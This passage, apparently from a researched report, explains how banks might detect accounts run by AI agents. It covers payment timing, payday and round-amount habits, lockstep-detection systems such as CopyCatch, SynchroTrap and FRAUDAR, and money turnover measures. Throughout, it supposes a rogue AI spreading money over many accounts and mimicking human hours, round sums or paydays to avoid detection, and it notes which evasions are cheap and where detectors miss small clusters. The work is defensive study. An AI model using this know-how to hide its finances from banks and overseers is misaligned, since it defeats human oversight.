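Permanent night work does not affect the amplitude, because sleeping by day only rotates the arrows. Alternating between day and night shifts does lower it. If half of the payments come from weeks when the worker's day starts twelve hours later, the two halves cancel and the amplitude drops to zero. Travel lowers the amplitude in the same way. A Londoner who makes half of a month's payments in Los Angeles has an amplitude of 0.41 when the payments are timed by the bank's clock. Using each shop's local time corrects this for card purchases, but not for transfers from a phone.

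Shared business accounts combine the working hours of several people, and a company with offices on three continents may have no quiet hours. A hotel or hospital may pay suppliers through the night, with a person making each payment.

Subscriptions can distort the results even more, because the merchant's software sets the time of each charge. If subscription charges at 3:00 replace ten of the 40 payments made by the sleeper who pays evenly between 7:00 and 23:00, the amplitude falls from 0.83 to 0.12 and the silent window disappears. Before running either test, the analyst should remove merchant-initiated charges and standing orders, as well as incoming payments, whose timing depends on the sender.

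Comparing customers with their own past avoids some of these errors. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues fitted a von Mises distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around the clock, to each customer's earlier payment times, then checked whether a new payment fell within the expected hours. In one example, a customer who has paid at 18:20, 20:35 and 22:30 is expected to pay next between 17:54 and 23:03, so a payment at 0:50 falls outside the range. Three payments are few for estimating such a range, and the paper recommends at least a week of history and preferably much more. Adding these time features to others that described spending habits increased the money saved by fraud detection by 13% on average, in a test on 236,735 card transactions from a European processing company.

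That study looked for thieves who take over an account with an established pattern. The method could also detect when a customer starts using an AI agent that pays bills at night. If an AI has run the account since it opened, there is no earlier human activity to compare against.

### Machines that keep human hours

An agent that buys when its owner asks has the same active hours and gaps between payments as its owner. Older software can behave this way too. Niedermayer and colleagues count crypto exchanges' deposit wallets, which handle customers' funds, as bots. If such a wallet forwards money whenever its one customer makes a deposit, its transfers probably follow that customer's daily rhythm, even though no person triggers them.

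Other programs are active during human hours because the people or institutions they deal with are. A payroll clerk may want the batch to run in the morning, when somebody can fix an error. A trading algorithm that trades evenly through the regular US stock market session (9:30 to 16:00) has an amplitude of 1.77, more than twice that of a person who is evenly active while awake.

An AI can also imitate human hours by holding its night-time payments until morning, which causes little trouble unless they are urgent. A flat profile is therefore more informative than a clear rhythm. If it covers several hundred payments that the account itself initiated, it is fair evidence that they don't follow one person's daily schedule, though a payment company serving the whole world would look the same. A clear rhythm suggests that human demand drives the activity, or that somebody programmed the account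 to keep those hours. It does not show that a person makes the payments, or that the person behind the demand controls the account. For example, a rogue AI that sold translations to customers in one country would earn its income during their day, and if it spent the money as it arrived, its payments would show the same rhythm.

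## Checking for human money habits

The tests so far use only the times of payments, but the amounts also reflect how people handle money. Many people spend more on payday, and many choose round sums when they can. A program earns no wages and has no obvious reason to prefer $20.00 to $19.63. An analyst might therefore use these habits as negative markers, counting the absence of both as evidence of machine control.

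### What a missing habit is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is:

LR = P(habit missing | machine) / P(habit missing | person)

When an account lacks a human money habit, the analyst divides the chance that a machine-run account would lack it by the chance that a person's account would, then multiplies the odds of machine control by the result.

A missing habit is informative only if nearly all human accounts show it. If no machine ever shows the habit and 1% of people lack it too, the ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. If 22% of people lack it, the ratio is about 4.5, and if half of them do, it is 2. In the earlier example, where 100 of a bank's million accounts are the target, the odds for a random account are 1 to 9,999. A ratio of 100 raises the chance that the account is a target to about 1 in 100, while a ratio of 4.5 raises it only to about 1 in 2,200.

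Each bank also sees only the accounts it holds. If an employer pays wages into an account at one bank and the customer buys everything with another bank's credit card, the first bank sees the payday and one card bill a month, while the second sees the shopping but no payday. The customer's habit of shopping after payday therefore doesn't show in either bank's records.

### Paydays

In *Harnessing naturally occurring data to measure the response of spending to income*, Gelman, Kariv and colleagues (2014) found that people's spending was about 70% above average on the day their regular wages or Social Security payments arrived, and stayed high for at least four more days. Standard economic theory predicts no such rise when people know the payment date in advance. The researchers used records from Check, an app that combined its users' bank and card transactions. From a random sample of about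 75,000 US users, covering 300 days in 2012 and 2013, they kept the roughly 23,000 who received these regular payments. They divided each user's spending on each day by that user's daily average and adjusted for the day of the week.

Much of this payday rise came from bills. When Gelman and colleagues removed cash withdrawals and every payment of at least $30 that recurred at regular intervals in exactly the same amount, the rise shrank by 40%, to roughly 42%. Bills that change from month to month, such as electricity, stayed in the data, so bills probably account for more of the rise than this. Spending on coffee and fast food, which people can easily spread out, barely rose. A good part of the payday rise may therefore come from customers who schedule their rent for the day after their wages arrive, and automatic payments produce that part without anybody touching the account.

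The rest of the rise was strongest among people with little cash. Users in the lowest third had enough in their accounts to cover five days of spending on average, compared with 159 days in the highest third. So a customer whose spending doesn't rise on payday may just have plenty of cash.

*The Liquid Hand-to-Mouth* (Olafsson and Pagel, 2018) instead found the response at all income levels, using data from a similar app in Iceland. According to the 2016 draft, spending on payday was 70% above average in the poorest tenth of users and 40% above average in the richest tenth. Spending also rose on restaurant meals and alcohol, and among people paid on unusual dates, so bills due around payday cannot explain all of the increase. Fewer than 3% of users had less than one day's spending left before they were paid. Olafsson and Pagel conclude that people follow rules of thumb about when to spend.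 Their data may be the cleaner of the two sets, since Icelanders rarely use cash and banks supplied the app to their online customers.

For detection, how much the payday response varies between people matters more than what causes it. When Olafsson and Pagel measured the response separately for each person, about 22% had none, and some spent less on payday than on other days. At least half had a substantial response. A missing payday response therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 4.5 in favor of a machine, even if no machine ever shows one.

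In practice the ratio is lower still, because spending on a single account varies a lot from day to day. Suppose a customer's daily spending has a standard deviation of 1.5 times its mean, and wages arrive monthly. After a year, average spending over the 12 paydays has a standard error of 1.5/√12, or 43% of a normal day's spending, so a true payday rise of 50% is barely larger than the standard error. It takes 36 paydays, or three years, for that rise to reach two standard errors. Many accounts also have no payday to test. More than two thirds of the Check sample had no regular pay by the study's definition.

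An AI that invests its income as soon as it arrives also shows a payday response, and its outgoing payments jump that day by far more than 70%. An analyst who looks only for a rise would mistake the account for a very impulsive person's. Human spending after payday usually goes to several shops over several days, so the number of payees helps tell the two apart.

### Round amounts

*Do consumers prefer round prices?* (Lynn, Flynn and Helion, 2013) found that customers chose round totals more often than chance in two pay-what-you-want settings and at a self-service petrol station. At the station, in upstate New York, 56% of purchases ended in .00 and another 7% in .01, according to a summary of the study. If the cents were random, each ending would account for 1%. The purchases ending in .01 probably came from customers who aimed for a whole dollar and let go of the handle slightly too late.

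The test for round amounts works best on payments where the payer chooses the amount, such as fuel purchases, tips, gifts, and transfers to friends. It works less well at a supermarket checkout, where the total depends on the prices of the goods. Cash withdrawals are no use, because cash machines give everybody round amounts.

In an example with invented shares, 30% of the payments from a hand-run account end in 00, because its owner often sends money to relatives, compared with 5% from an account that pays suppliers' invoices. In 24 payments, the analyst expects about seven ending in 00 from the first account and one from the second. A sensible rule is to classify the account as hand-run if at least four do. This rule misclassifies the invoice account 3.0% of the time and the hand-run account 4.2% of the time, and no smaller sample keeps both errors below 5%. A consumer who makes the US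 average of 47 payments a month reaches 24 in about two weeks. But if shops set most of the customer's prices and only 10% of the payments end in 00, the analyst needs about 290 payments, or six months of data, to keep both errors below 5%.

Suppose that exactly one of the 24 payments ends in 00. The chance of this is 36.9% for the invoice account and 0.2% for the hand-run one, so the likelihood ratio is about 187. This ratio assumes that every person behaves like the owner of the hand-run account. If one person in ten pays round sums as rarely as the invoice account does, the chance for a random person rises to 3.9%. The ratio then drops to 9.5, and collecting more payments can never raise it above 10.

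The invoice account might also belong to a bookkeeper who types in every payment by hand. The test can show that somebody other than the payer set the amounts, but not whether a person or a program paid them.

### Missing round numbers on crypto exchanges

Traders also choose their own amounts. A 2021 draft of *Crypto Wash Trading* cites research that found trades on the New York, Nasdaq and London exchanges cluster at multiples of 500 shares. In the published version, Cong, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy, by checking whether such clusters were missing. Crypto exchanges had a motive to fake volume because a leading website ranked them by it. Programs usually make the fake trades, often in random sizes.

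The data covered 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges, from July to November 2019. The three exchanges with a New York licence served as the benchmark. Cong and colleagues compared the number of trades at each round size with the number at the most common unrounded size nearby. On Bitstamp, one of the licensed exchanges, 16.42% of bitcoin trades between 0.015 and 0.025 were for exactly 0.02, while no unrounded size in that range exceeded 2.54%. All three licensed exchanges showed clusters at round sizes in every currency they traded. Among the 16 unlicensed exchanges with the least web traffic, half showed none in any currency.

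Another test used Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The digit 1 should come first 30.1% of the time and 9 only 4.6%. For example, a sum that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends much longer with a leading 1. On Coinbase, another licensed exchange, 32.75% of bitcoin trades started with 1. All the licensed exchanges passed this test in every currency, while half of the 16 low-traffic exchanges failed it in at least one. A third test, on the frequency of very large trades, gave similar results.

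Cong and colleagues used the ratio of unrounded to round trades to estimate how much volume was fake. About 30% of trades on the licensed exchanges were round, so genuine trading should have about 70 unrounded trades for every 30 round ones. Suppose an unlicensed exchange reports 1,000 trades and only 60 are round. At that ratio, 140 of the unrounded trades would be genuine, and the other 800 trades, or 80% of the total, would be counted as fake. Cong and colleagues actually used weekly volumes and a regression instead of a fixed ratio, and classified 77.5% of all volume on the unlicensed exchanges as wash trading. The average was 53.4% for the ten better-known exchanges and 81.7% for the rest.

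When Cong and colleagues used two licensed exchanges to estimate the share of fake volume on the third, they got less than 5% on average, so the method labels little real volume as fake on exchanges of that kind. But it assumes that legitimate trading programs are equally common on licensed and unlicensed exchanges, and the estimate would be too high if unlicensed exchanges attracted more of them. Controlling for an exchange's age, rank and web traffic lowered the average estimate for unlicensed exchanges from over 70% to about 61%. Cong and colleagues also cite leaked account records from Mt. Gox, a now-closed exchange, which show traders filling their own orders.

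The method applies only partly to bank accounts. It estimates the share of trades on a whole exchange that are fake, but does not identify the accounts behind them. Since most honest trades are unrounded, a single unrounded trade is not evidence of fakery. The fake trades also came from simple scripts not designed to pass these tests, and Cong and colleagues expect wash traders to adapt.

Benford's law is harder still to use on one account. A household that pays $950 in rent and $9.99 for each of three subscriptions has far more amounts starting with nine than the law predicts, even though all the amounts are real. A large company's invoices may fit the law well whether a clerk or a program pays them. The law is better suited to finding made-up amounts than automated payments.

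### Ordinary accounts without the habits

Many ordinary accounts would fail these tests. An account used only for automatic bill payments has few round amounts. A savings account may receive no wages and make no purchases, so it has no payday response. If its owner set up a monthly transfer of $200, perhaps years ago, every deposit is round even though software makes them all.

An agent can inherit both habits from its owner. If it shops with the owner's wages, its spending rises when those wages arrive, and if the owner asks it to send a friend $50, the payment is round. But the assistant in Gorelov's example moves anything above $2,000 into savings. When the balance is $2,413.27, it transfers $413.27 and leaves exactly $2,000.00, so a test of payment amounts misses the round number in the balance.

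Round amounts can also have causes other than a preference for round numbers. Software that charges a fixed price per request produces the same amount repeatedly, and people who want to avoid a legally required report may keep their deposits just below its threshold. The analyst should set these transactions aside before measuring how often a customer chooses round sums.

### Language models have habits of their own

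Older payment programs used amounts that somebody had set. An agent built on a language model may choose an amount itself, and it learned from text that people wrote. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) examined how 18 families of openly available models respond when asked for a random whole number. Ansari calculated the probability that each model assigned to every possible answer, instead of collecting thousands of answers.

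Models trained to follow instructions strongly favoured certain numbers. For numbers from 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 model set-ups. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42. These models almost never gave a multiple of 10. Ansari also tested versions trained only to continue text, and those gave multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance. The models therefore seem to avoid round numbers because of their training to follow instructions, and not directly because of the human text they learned from.

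People also avoid round numbers when they try to be random. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) cites a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, who favoured numbers such as 7, 37 and 73 and rarely picked multiples of 10. The same people may well stop a petrol pump at exactly $30.00, because there they want a tidy total. Results from random-number tasks are therefore weak evidence of the amounts a model would choose for payments.

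Investment advice is a closer comparison. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked them to divide each client's money among 20 products. The models answered in percentages, and even round percentages rarely produce round payments. For example, putting 15% of $8,437 into a bond fund means a payment of $1,265.55. If a model favours round percentages, an analyst could find them by dividing each payment by the balance before it. That test would also flag a person who saves exactly 10% of every pay cheque.

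Amounts invented by a model may also fit Benford's law, which favours small leading digits, better than random amounts would. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open models on tasks in which every digit was correct equally often, and found that the models produced too many small digits, a skew similar to that in their training text. Nobody appears to have tested this on payments.

Purchases may reveal more about the model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows, and shuffled their positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the same Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. None of the three bought certain brands of stapler. All three preferred the top row but differed in which columns they preferred. An "Overall Pick" label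 raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini.

Some of these biases resemble those of human shoppers, who also favour products near the top of a page and products that a platform recommends. The agents' sensitivity to price was also in the human range. A preference peculiar to its model might reveal an agent, but such preferences don't last. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. All three models are now out of date, so a detector based on their preferences would need new measurements.

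A bank would see little of this anyway. Its ledger shows that a customer paid a shop $89.95, but not which watch they bought or where it appeared on the page. The shop can see both, and a broker can see which funds a customer holds. Ross and Lo found that the GPT-5.4 models gave different clients fairly similar portfolios, and that web search made the portfolios more alike. But a person who asks a chatbot for advice and places the orders by hand would end up with the same funds as an agent that trades alone.

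An AI can easily avoid most of these markers. Rounding its payments takes one line of code, as does drawing amounts from a random number generator instead of choosing them itself. Faking a convincing payday takes more work and money, because someone has to send regular wages from an account that looks like an employer's, and some of the money has to be spent at real shops.

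## Finding accounts that act together

An AI that spreads its money over a hundred accounts can make each one transact at the hours a person would, at irregular intervals and in round amounts. The AI will find it harder to keep the accounts from resembling one another, because they serve the same ends and probably run on the same machines. By 2013 Facebook was searching for lockstep behaviour, in which many accounts do the same things at nearly the same times more often than chance would explain.

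In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014), Cao, Yang and colleagues suggest that accounts act in lockstep partly because of attackers' costs. An attacker has a limited number of machines and internet addresses, so tends to run many accounts from the same few. Buyers of fake followers also want a certain number by a deadline, so the attacker has to do the work within a few days. An AI might maintain accounts without human labour, but it would still have to rent servers and pay bills on time.

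### Overlap between two accounts

Suppose two accounts each make 40 payments in a 30-day month, and the analyst records each payment as a combination of payee and hour. A transfer to a certain savings fund between 7:00 and 8:00 on 3 June is one combination. If the accounts share 30 combinations, there are 50 different ones in total, the 30 shared and ten more from each account. The Jaccard overlap divides the shared combinations by the total:

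J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 30/50 = 0.6

The month has 720 hours. If each account picked 40 of them at random, about 2.2 (40 × 40/720) would coincide, and J would be about 0.03 even if the payees didn't have to match.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability that two such accounts share a given number of hours. For eight hours or more, it is about 1 in 1,100. A bank with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so some 460 million pairs would share that many hours by chance. The threshold must rise to 18 shared hours before the expected number of chance pairs falls to 0.01.

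*Patterns of trading profiles at the Nordic Stock Exchange* (2015) applies this distribution to investors who bought or sold on the same days, with two corrections for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons, left a network of 576 investors in Nokia shares. A looser correction, which limits the expected share of false links, left 1,518 investors.

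But real customers don't pick their hours at random. If both customers pay only between 7:00 and 23:00, 480 hours remain and the expected number of coincidences rises to 3.3. If they also share a payday and each makes 20 of their 40 payments in the two days after it, those payments fall within 32 hours and an average of 12.5 coincide. Bills distort the baseline even more, because a company may collect from all its customers at once. Two strangers who each keep an account only for bills, and owe the same 12 companies on the same dates, have an overlap of 1.

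Removing merchant-initiated charges partly corrects the baseline. The analyst can then compare the remaining overlap in transaction times with the overlap among ordinary customers who share a payday, instead of with the overlap expected if transactions occurred at random hours.

### CopyCatch: the same targets in the same windows

A controller may run hundreds of accounts, so comparing pairs is only a starting point. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) searches for whole groups among Facebook users who had Liked the Pages of businesses and celebrities. Attackers inflated Like counts to make Pages look popular. The method looks for at least n users who all Liked the same m or more Pages, with their Likes for each Page falling within a set length of time. Each Page has its own time window, so a group may Like one Page in January and the next in July. A looser version lets each user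 miss some of the Pages.

Finding the largest such group exactly is too slow on a big network, so CopyCatch starts from a single Like and improves the group in two alternating steps:

1. It keeps the Pages fixed and slides each Page's window to cover more users and Likes.
2. It keeps the windows fixed and replaces a Page with another that covers everyone the old one did, and more.

Neither step can make the result worse, so the process eventually stops, but the group it finds may not be the largest. Facebook therefore ran it from many random starting points. A test on 3.3 billion Likes began with 11 runs of 1,000 starting points each. After those, only 13% of the users caught in an average further run were new.

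The largest dataset had 10.4 billion Likes. Nobody knew which were genuine, so Beutel and colleagues had 22 random clusters investigated by hand. All 22 involved deception, though with so small a sample the true share could be as low as 87%. Only five of the clusters consisted of fake accounts. In 13, malicious browser extensions had produced the Likes, and the other four came from malware, stolen passwords and trickery. Most clusters therefore involved real people who had lost control of some of what their accounts did. A bank's customers could be in the same position if an outside program made payments from their accounts.

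CopyCatch also limits how fast a group can act. In Beutel and colleagues' example, the limits are 20 users, five Pages and one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on the first four Pages. From the fifth Page on, only 19 accounts a week can Like each Page without forming a detectable group. Waiting a few months doesn't help, because every Page has its own window. A bank with the same limits would slow down a controller whose accounts pay many of the same payees, but it would miss 1,000 accounts that all pay a single collector, so many-to-one deposits need a separate test.

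### SynchroTrap: clusters of similar pairs

A user can Like a Page only once, but customers pay the same shop repeatedly. SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues built for Facebook and Instagram, allows for repeated actions. It records each action as a user, a time and a "constraint object", which is either something the attacker has few of, such as an internet address, or something the attacker is targeting, such as an Instagram account whose owner wants followers. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

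SynchroTrap computes the Jaccard overlap for each pair of users over a longer period, such as a week, and links the pairs that score above a threshold. Every set of connected users becomes a cluster. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three are in one cluster, even if A and C never did anything together. To save computing time, the system compares only users who have an object in common. A bank could likewise skip pairs of accounts that never paid the same payee.

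In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts across five kinds of activity, including logins and photo uploads. Facebook's security team inspected random samples and confirmed 99.0% of the accounts caught for Page Likes, 99.7% of those caught for following people on Instagram, and 100% in the other three activities. Where Facebook could compare these results with its other defences, those defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts.

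This precision applies only to large clusters. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 users because almost everyone in larger clusters proved malicious. A controller with 100 accounts would have escaped detection, and the study has no estimate of how many malicious accounts the system missed.

Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that can act on one object without detection. For w matching windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them. With one-hour windows and a one-week period, w is 168 and the limit exceeds 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the proof offers no practical protection. Attackers who spread out their actions do need more internet addresses, and they miss deadlines. An AI that only needs to pay its server bill by the end of the month has less to lose from spreading out its payments.

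### FRAUDAR: dense blocks and camouflage

A controller with time to spare can stagger its payments, but if the accounts still pay the same unusual payees, the connections remain. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, therefore ignored time and looked for dense blocks, meaning groups of users and targets with many links between them. Applied to payments, the score of a group S is

g(S) = (sum of the weights of the links inside S) / (number of accounts and payees in S)

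The weight of a link between an account and a payee is 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of accounts that pay the payee. Suppose 20 accounts all pay the same ten obscure payees. This group has 200 links among 30 members, counting both accounts and payees, or 6.7 links per member. Suppose also that 10,000 ordinary customers all pay the same eight national companies. Their group has 80,000 links among 10,008 members, or 8.0 per member, so it looks more suspicious if links are unweighted. But the total weight per member is only 0.87 for the ordinary customers' group, compared with 2.07 for the group of 20 accounts.

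FRAUDAR starts with every account and payee in the network. It removes the one that contributes least to the score, records the score of what is left, and repeats this until nothing remains. It then returns the set with the highest recorded score, which is at least half the highest possible score.

Fraudsters sometimes add ordinary activity to make an account look normal, which is called camouflage. If the 20 accounts also buy groceries at popular supermarkets, their score as a group doesn't change, because the weights depend on how many customers a payee has, not on what else an account does. This protection against camouflage is weaker when the shared payees are popular. If an AI's accounts all pay a large cloud company, for example, they are harder to distinguish from that company's honest customers.

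Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by planting 200 fake users and 200 fake products in a sample of Amazon reviews. They used four arrangements, ranging from no camouflage to hijacked accounts. When at least 4% of all possible links between the fake users and fake products were present, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 on the F measure in every arrangement. The F measure combines precision with the share of fakes found, and its maximum is 1.

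In a 2009 record of 1.47 billion Twitter follows, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links present. Hooi and colleagues checked 125 of the followers and 125 of the followed accounts without using the follow data. They classified 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of undetected accounts with similar follower counts and 12% of random undetected accounts. This is much weaker confirmation than SynchroTrap's, although some fraudulent accounts may have looked genuine. Many accounts in the block advertised the same two follower-buying services. Separate owners could have used the same service, so even a block this dense may not have had a single controller.

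### Lockstep in payments and share trading

Later methods make more allowance for honest users. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) scores a group's synchrony, which is 1 when every account connects to all the same targets and to nothing else. It also models honest users who connect to a group's targets by accident, or who share an internet address or device with the group. The paper mentions a popular Chinese microblogging site that sometimes made users follow accounts they had not chosen, so unrelated users ended up following the same accounts.

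A few studies have used financial data. The *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods* (2019) describes a dense-block method that its developers tried on a network of bank accounts. According to the survey, the method finds blocks of different densities better than earlier methods did, but this doesn't show who controlled the accounts. *Dupin* (2025) describes work with Grab, a Southeast Asian company that runs a payment and food delivery platform. The system can weight links by the amount of money, and it separates ordinary customers who use coupons at many merchants from smaller groups that repeatedly make the same transactions. It is meant to find people who abuse discounts, which a group of friends could do with their own accounts.

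Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, tracked individual investors in Nokia shares and found many clusters that were highly synchronised, both in when they traded and in whether they bought or sold. In several clusters, certain categories of investor were unusually common. Similar investors reacting to the same news would produce this result without anyone coordinating them. A bank that treated synchronised trading as proof of common control could have accused many people who had independently made the same decision.

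### Shared software without a shared controller

AI agents make such coincidences more likely. Suppose two strangers use an assistant like the one in Gorelov's example, and it moves their spare cash into the same savings fund every morning at seven. Each of them also makes ten other payments by hand each month. In a 30-day month they share 30 combinations of payee and hour out of 50, so their overlap is 0.6, as in the first example.

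If 50,000 customers use that assistant, SynchroTrap's method puts them all in one cluster. In 2013 a large cluster was better evidence of an attack than a small one, but once agents are common, the largest clusters may just be customers who use the same popular assistant.

On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, software can supply both the schedule and the task. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, OpenClaw agents that join the site fetch a checklist from its server each time their scheduler wakes them, and carry it out step by step. Editing that one file could change what thousands of agents with different owners do. The agents need not act at the same moment, because their schedulers can start at different times. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) looked for a common four-hour cycle in the site's first week and found at most weak synchronisation. Using the same scheduler may therefore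 synchronise accounts only weakly, unless the schedule is tied to the clock, as with a transfer at seven.

Moltbook also has a disputed case of common control. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the total in the data Li first analysed, and nearly all of their dated comments came on 5 February 2026. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts.

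However, separate programs that watch for new posts would also comment within seconds of one another. *Fast Response or Silence* found that the median wait for a reply was 4.55 seconds among Moltbook comments that got one, so short gaps were common on the site before the four accounts became busy. The text of the comments is also inconclusive. Each account's comments varied more than a typical user's. Li acknowledges that this is evidence against a single operator, although a single operator could have varied the prompts on purpose.

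Ownership records are much more informative about control. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which examined the site's unsecured database and found that about 17,000 human accounts ran its claimed 1.5 million agents, or 88 per owner. Many agents on the site therefore shared a controller, but identifying which ones required the database.

Agents built on one model may also choose the same payees. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one watch 45% of the time. At that rate, two unrelated customers using that agent would both get the watch about 20% of the time. Telling an agent to ignore a product's position on the page did not significantly reduce its bias, so differences in owners' instructions may not make the choices much more varied. If an update changes a model's preferences, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a bank could see thousands of customers switch payees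 in the same week.

Different models can also behave alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and asked each how it would trade. They subtracted the part of each answer that the gap between the share's price and its true value could explain, then measured how far the remainders agreed. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N traders is

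(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term disappears as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. More capable models agreed more. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but seven models are too few to rule out an effect. The study also averaged five answers per situation, which removes some randomness, so two real customers' agents acting once each would probably agree less.

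In a second experiment in the same study, agents in a simulated market all read the same eight comments, which claimed that the share's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. News or product descriptions could similarly push many customers' agents into the same transactions. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes a model in which agents act more alike when they share infrastructure or respond to the same signals, and less alike when their AI models differ. The first experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests that buying models from different companies may not make agents' behavior much more varied.

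### Links that point to one controller

A bank first needs a better comparison group. If it knows which customers use a certain agent, it can measure the overlap among them and look for accounts that exceed it. An overlap of 0.6 would be very unlikely if accounts acted at random hours, but it is normal among users of the savings assistant. Among those users, 30 more shared payments to obscure payees would be suspicious. For this comparison, either agents must identify themselves or the bank must recognise them at login.

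A shared funding source is useful evidence when it funds few of the bank's customers. Suppose 20 accounts in the 50,000-customer cluster received their first deposit from the same outside account. If that account belongs to an employer who pays 5,000 of the bank's customers, the link means little. If it has funded only 25 of the bank's million customers, 20 is far more than the one or two you would expect in the cluster by chance. The account holders could still be a family or the staff of a small firm, since relatives and colleagues often choose the same products. Researchers use similar funding links to group cryptocurrency wallets.

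Shared devices and internet addresses need more careful interpretation than they did in 2013, when Cao and colleagues already found a few addresses with more than 100,000 daily users. If an AI company runs its customers' agents in its own data centres, the agents may log in for thousands of unrelated customers from the same addresses with nearly identical browsers, which shows only that the customers share a supplier. A phone or security key that approves payments for 40 accounts is much stronger evidence that the accounts act together, because customers of the same AI company would normally each have their own.

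Where the money goes may be the most useful evidence of whether accounts are acting together. Unrelated people whose agents shop at the same store pay a business that has many other customers, and they receive separate deliveries. If 40 accounts instead send most of their money to a few private accounts with no other income, a shared shopping agent does not explain the pattern. A controller can pass the money through more accounts first, but each extra transfer takes time and gives a bank another chance to stop it.

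The bank can also watch what happens after it freezes one account. If the accounts that used to pay the frozen one all switch to the same new payee within an hour, while other users of the same agent carry on as before, they probably have a common controller. But the agent might reroute payments automatically when one fails, so the bank should check how it handles failed payments for customers the bank already knows.

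None of these links shows who controls the accounts. A bookkeeper authorised to pay bills for 40 small businesses may use one device and one program for all of them and pay many of the same suppliers.

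## Measuring how fast money moves through an account

Accounts that share no payees or devices can still hold money for similar lengths of time. Banks already measure how quickly money leaves an account after it arrives, mostly to catch people who pass on stolen funds. An AI that reinvested its income immediately would score high on these measures, but so would many honest businesses.

### Turnover, dwell time and pass-through ratio

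Turnover compares the money that leaves an account with the money kept in it. If F is the total outflow over a period of length T, and M is the average balance, then

turnover = F / (M × T)

Suppose an account receives $1,000 every Monday, sends it all out a day later, and is otherwise empty. It holds $1,000 for one day in seven, so its average balance is $143 and its turnover is 7 per week. If the owner also keeps $9,000 of savings there, the average balance rises to $9,143 and turnover drops to 0.11 per week, even though the weekly deposit leaves as fast as before.

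Dwell time is how long money stays in the account before leaving. The average weights each amount a by the time t that it stayed:

dwell time = Σ at / Σ a

When balances and spending habits are steady, the average dwell time is 1 divided by the turnover. *Inverse estimation of the transfer velocity of money* (Mattsson, Luedtke and Takes, 2022) measured both for Sarafu, a Kenyan community currency whose users' spending habits were far from steady. People had held the money they spent for 1.4 weeks on average, equivalent to 0.70 transfers a week, but the turnover formula gave only 0.31. About 56% of the currency was effectively idle, so it raised the average balance without adding to spending.

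The pass-through ratio is the share of incoming money that leaves again within a set time w:

pass-through ratio = (incoming money that leaves within w) / (all incoming money)

Dwell time and the pass-through ratio both need a rule for deciding which money left, since a balance mixes old deposits with new ones. In the account with $9,000 of savings, Tuesday's payment uses Monday's deposit under a last-in-first-out rule, so the ratio for a two-day window is 1. Mattsson and colleagues used a "well-mixed" rule, which draws each payment proportionally from everything in the account. Under that rule, only $100 of Monday's $1,000 leaves on Tuesday, and the ratio is 0.1. If the oldest money leaves first, the ratio is 0. A bank looking for relayed money should prefer last-in-first-out, because otherwise an old balance can hide a new deposit that leaves at once.

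The length of the window matters just as much. A household that earns $3,000 a month and spends $2,900 has a ratio of 0.97 over 30 days, about the same as the ratio for a criminal's account. Over one hour, the household's ratio is probably close to zero. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses windows of one hour, 24 hours and seven days. With any window, the analyst should exclude deposits made less than one full window ago, or the ratio will be too low.

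Even flagging only money that leaves an account within minutes catches some ordinary customers. *Networks of monetary flow at native resolution* (2019) traced money through a mobile payment system where people deposit cash to pay a bill. It lists durations of 0.26 and 27.1 hours for such payments, so some people pay within about 16 minutes and others wait a day or more. Hardship also speeds up spending. In Nairobi, transfers of the average Sarafu unit in active use rose from less than one a week to more than three in April 2020, as pandemic restrictions cut incomes.

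### Why these measures suit money mules

A money mule is someone who receives criminals' money in their account and forwards it, knowingly or not. The money has to leave the account quickly because the victim may soon report the theft, and a bank can then freeze whatever is left.

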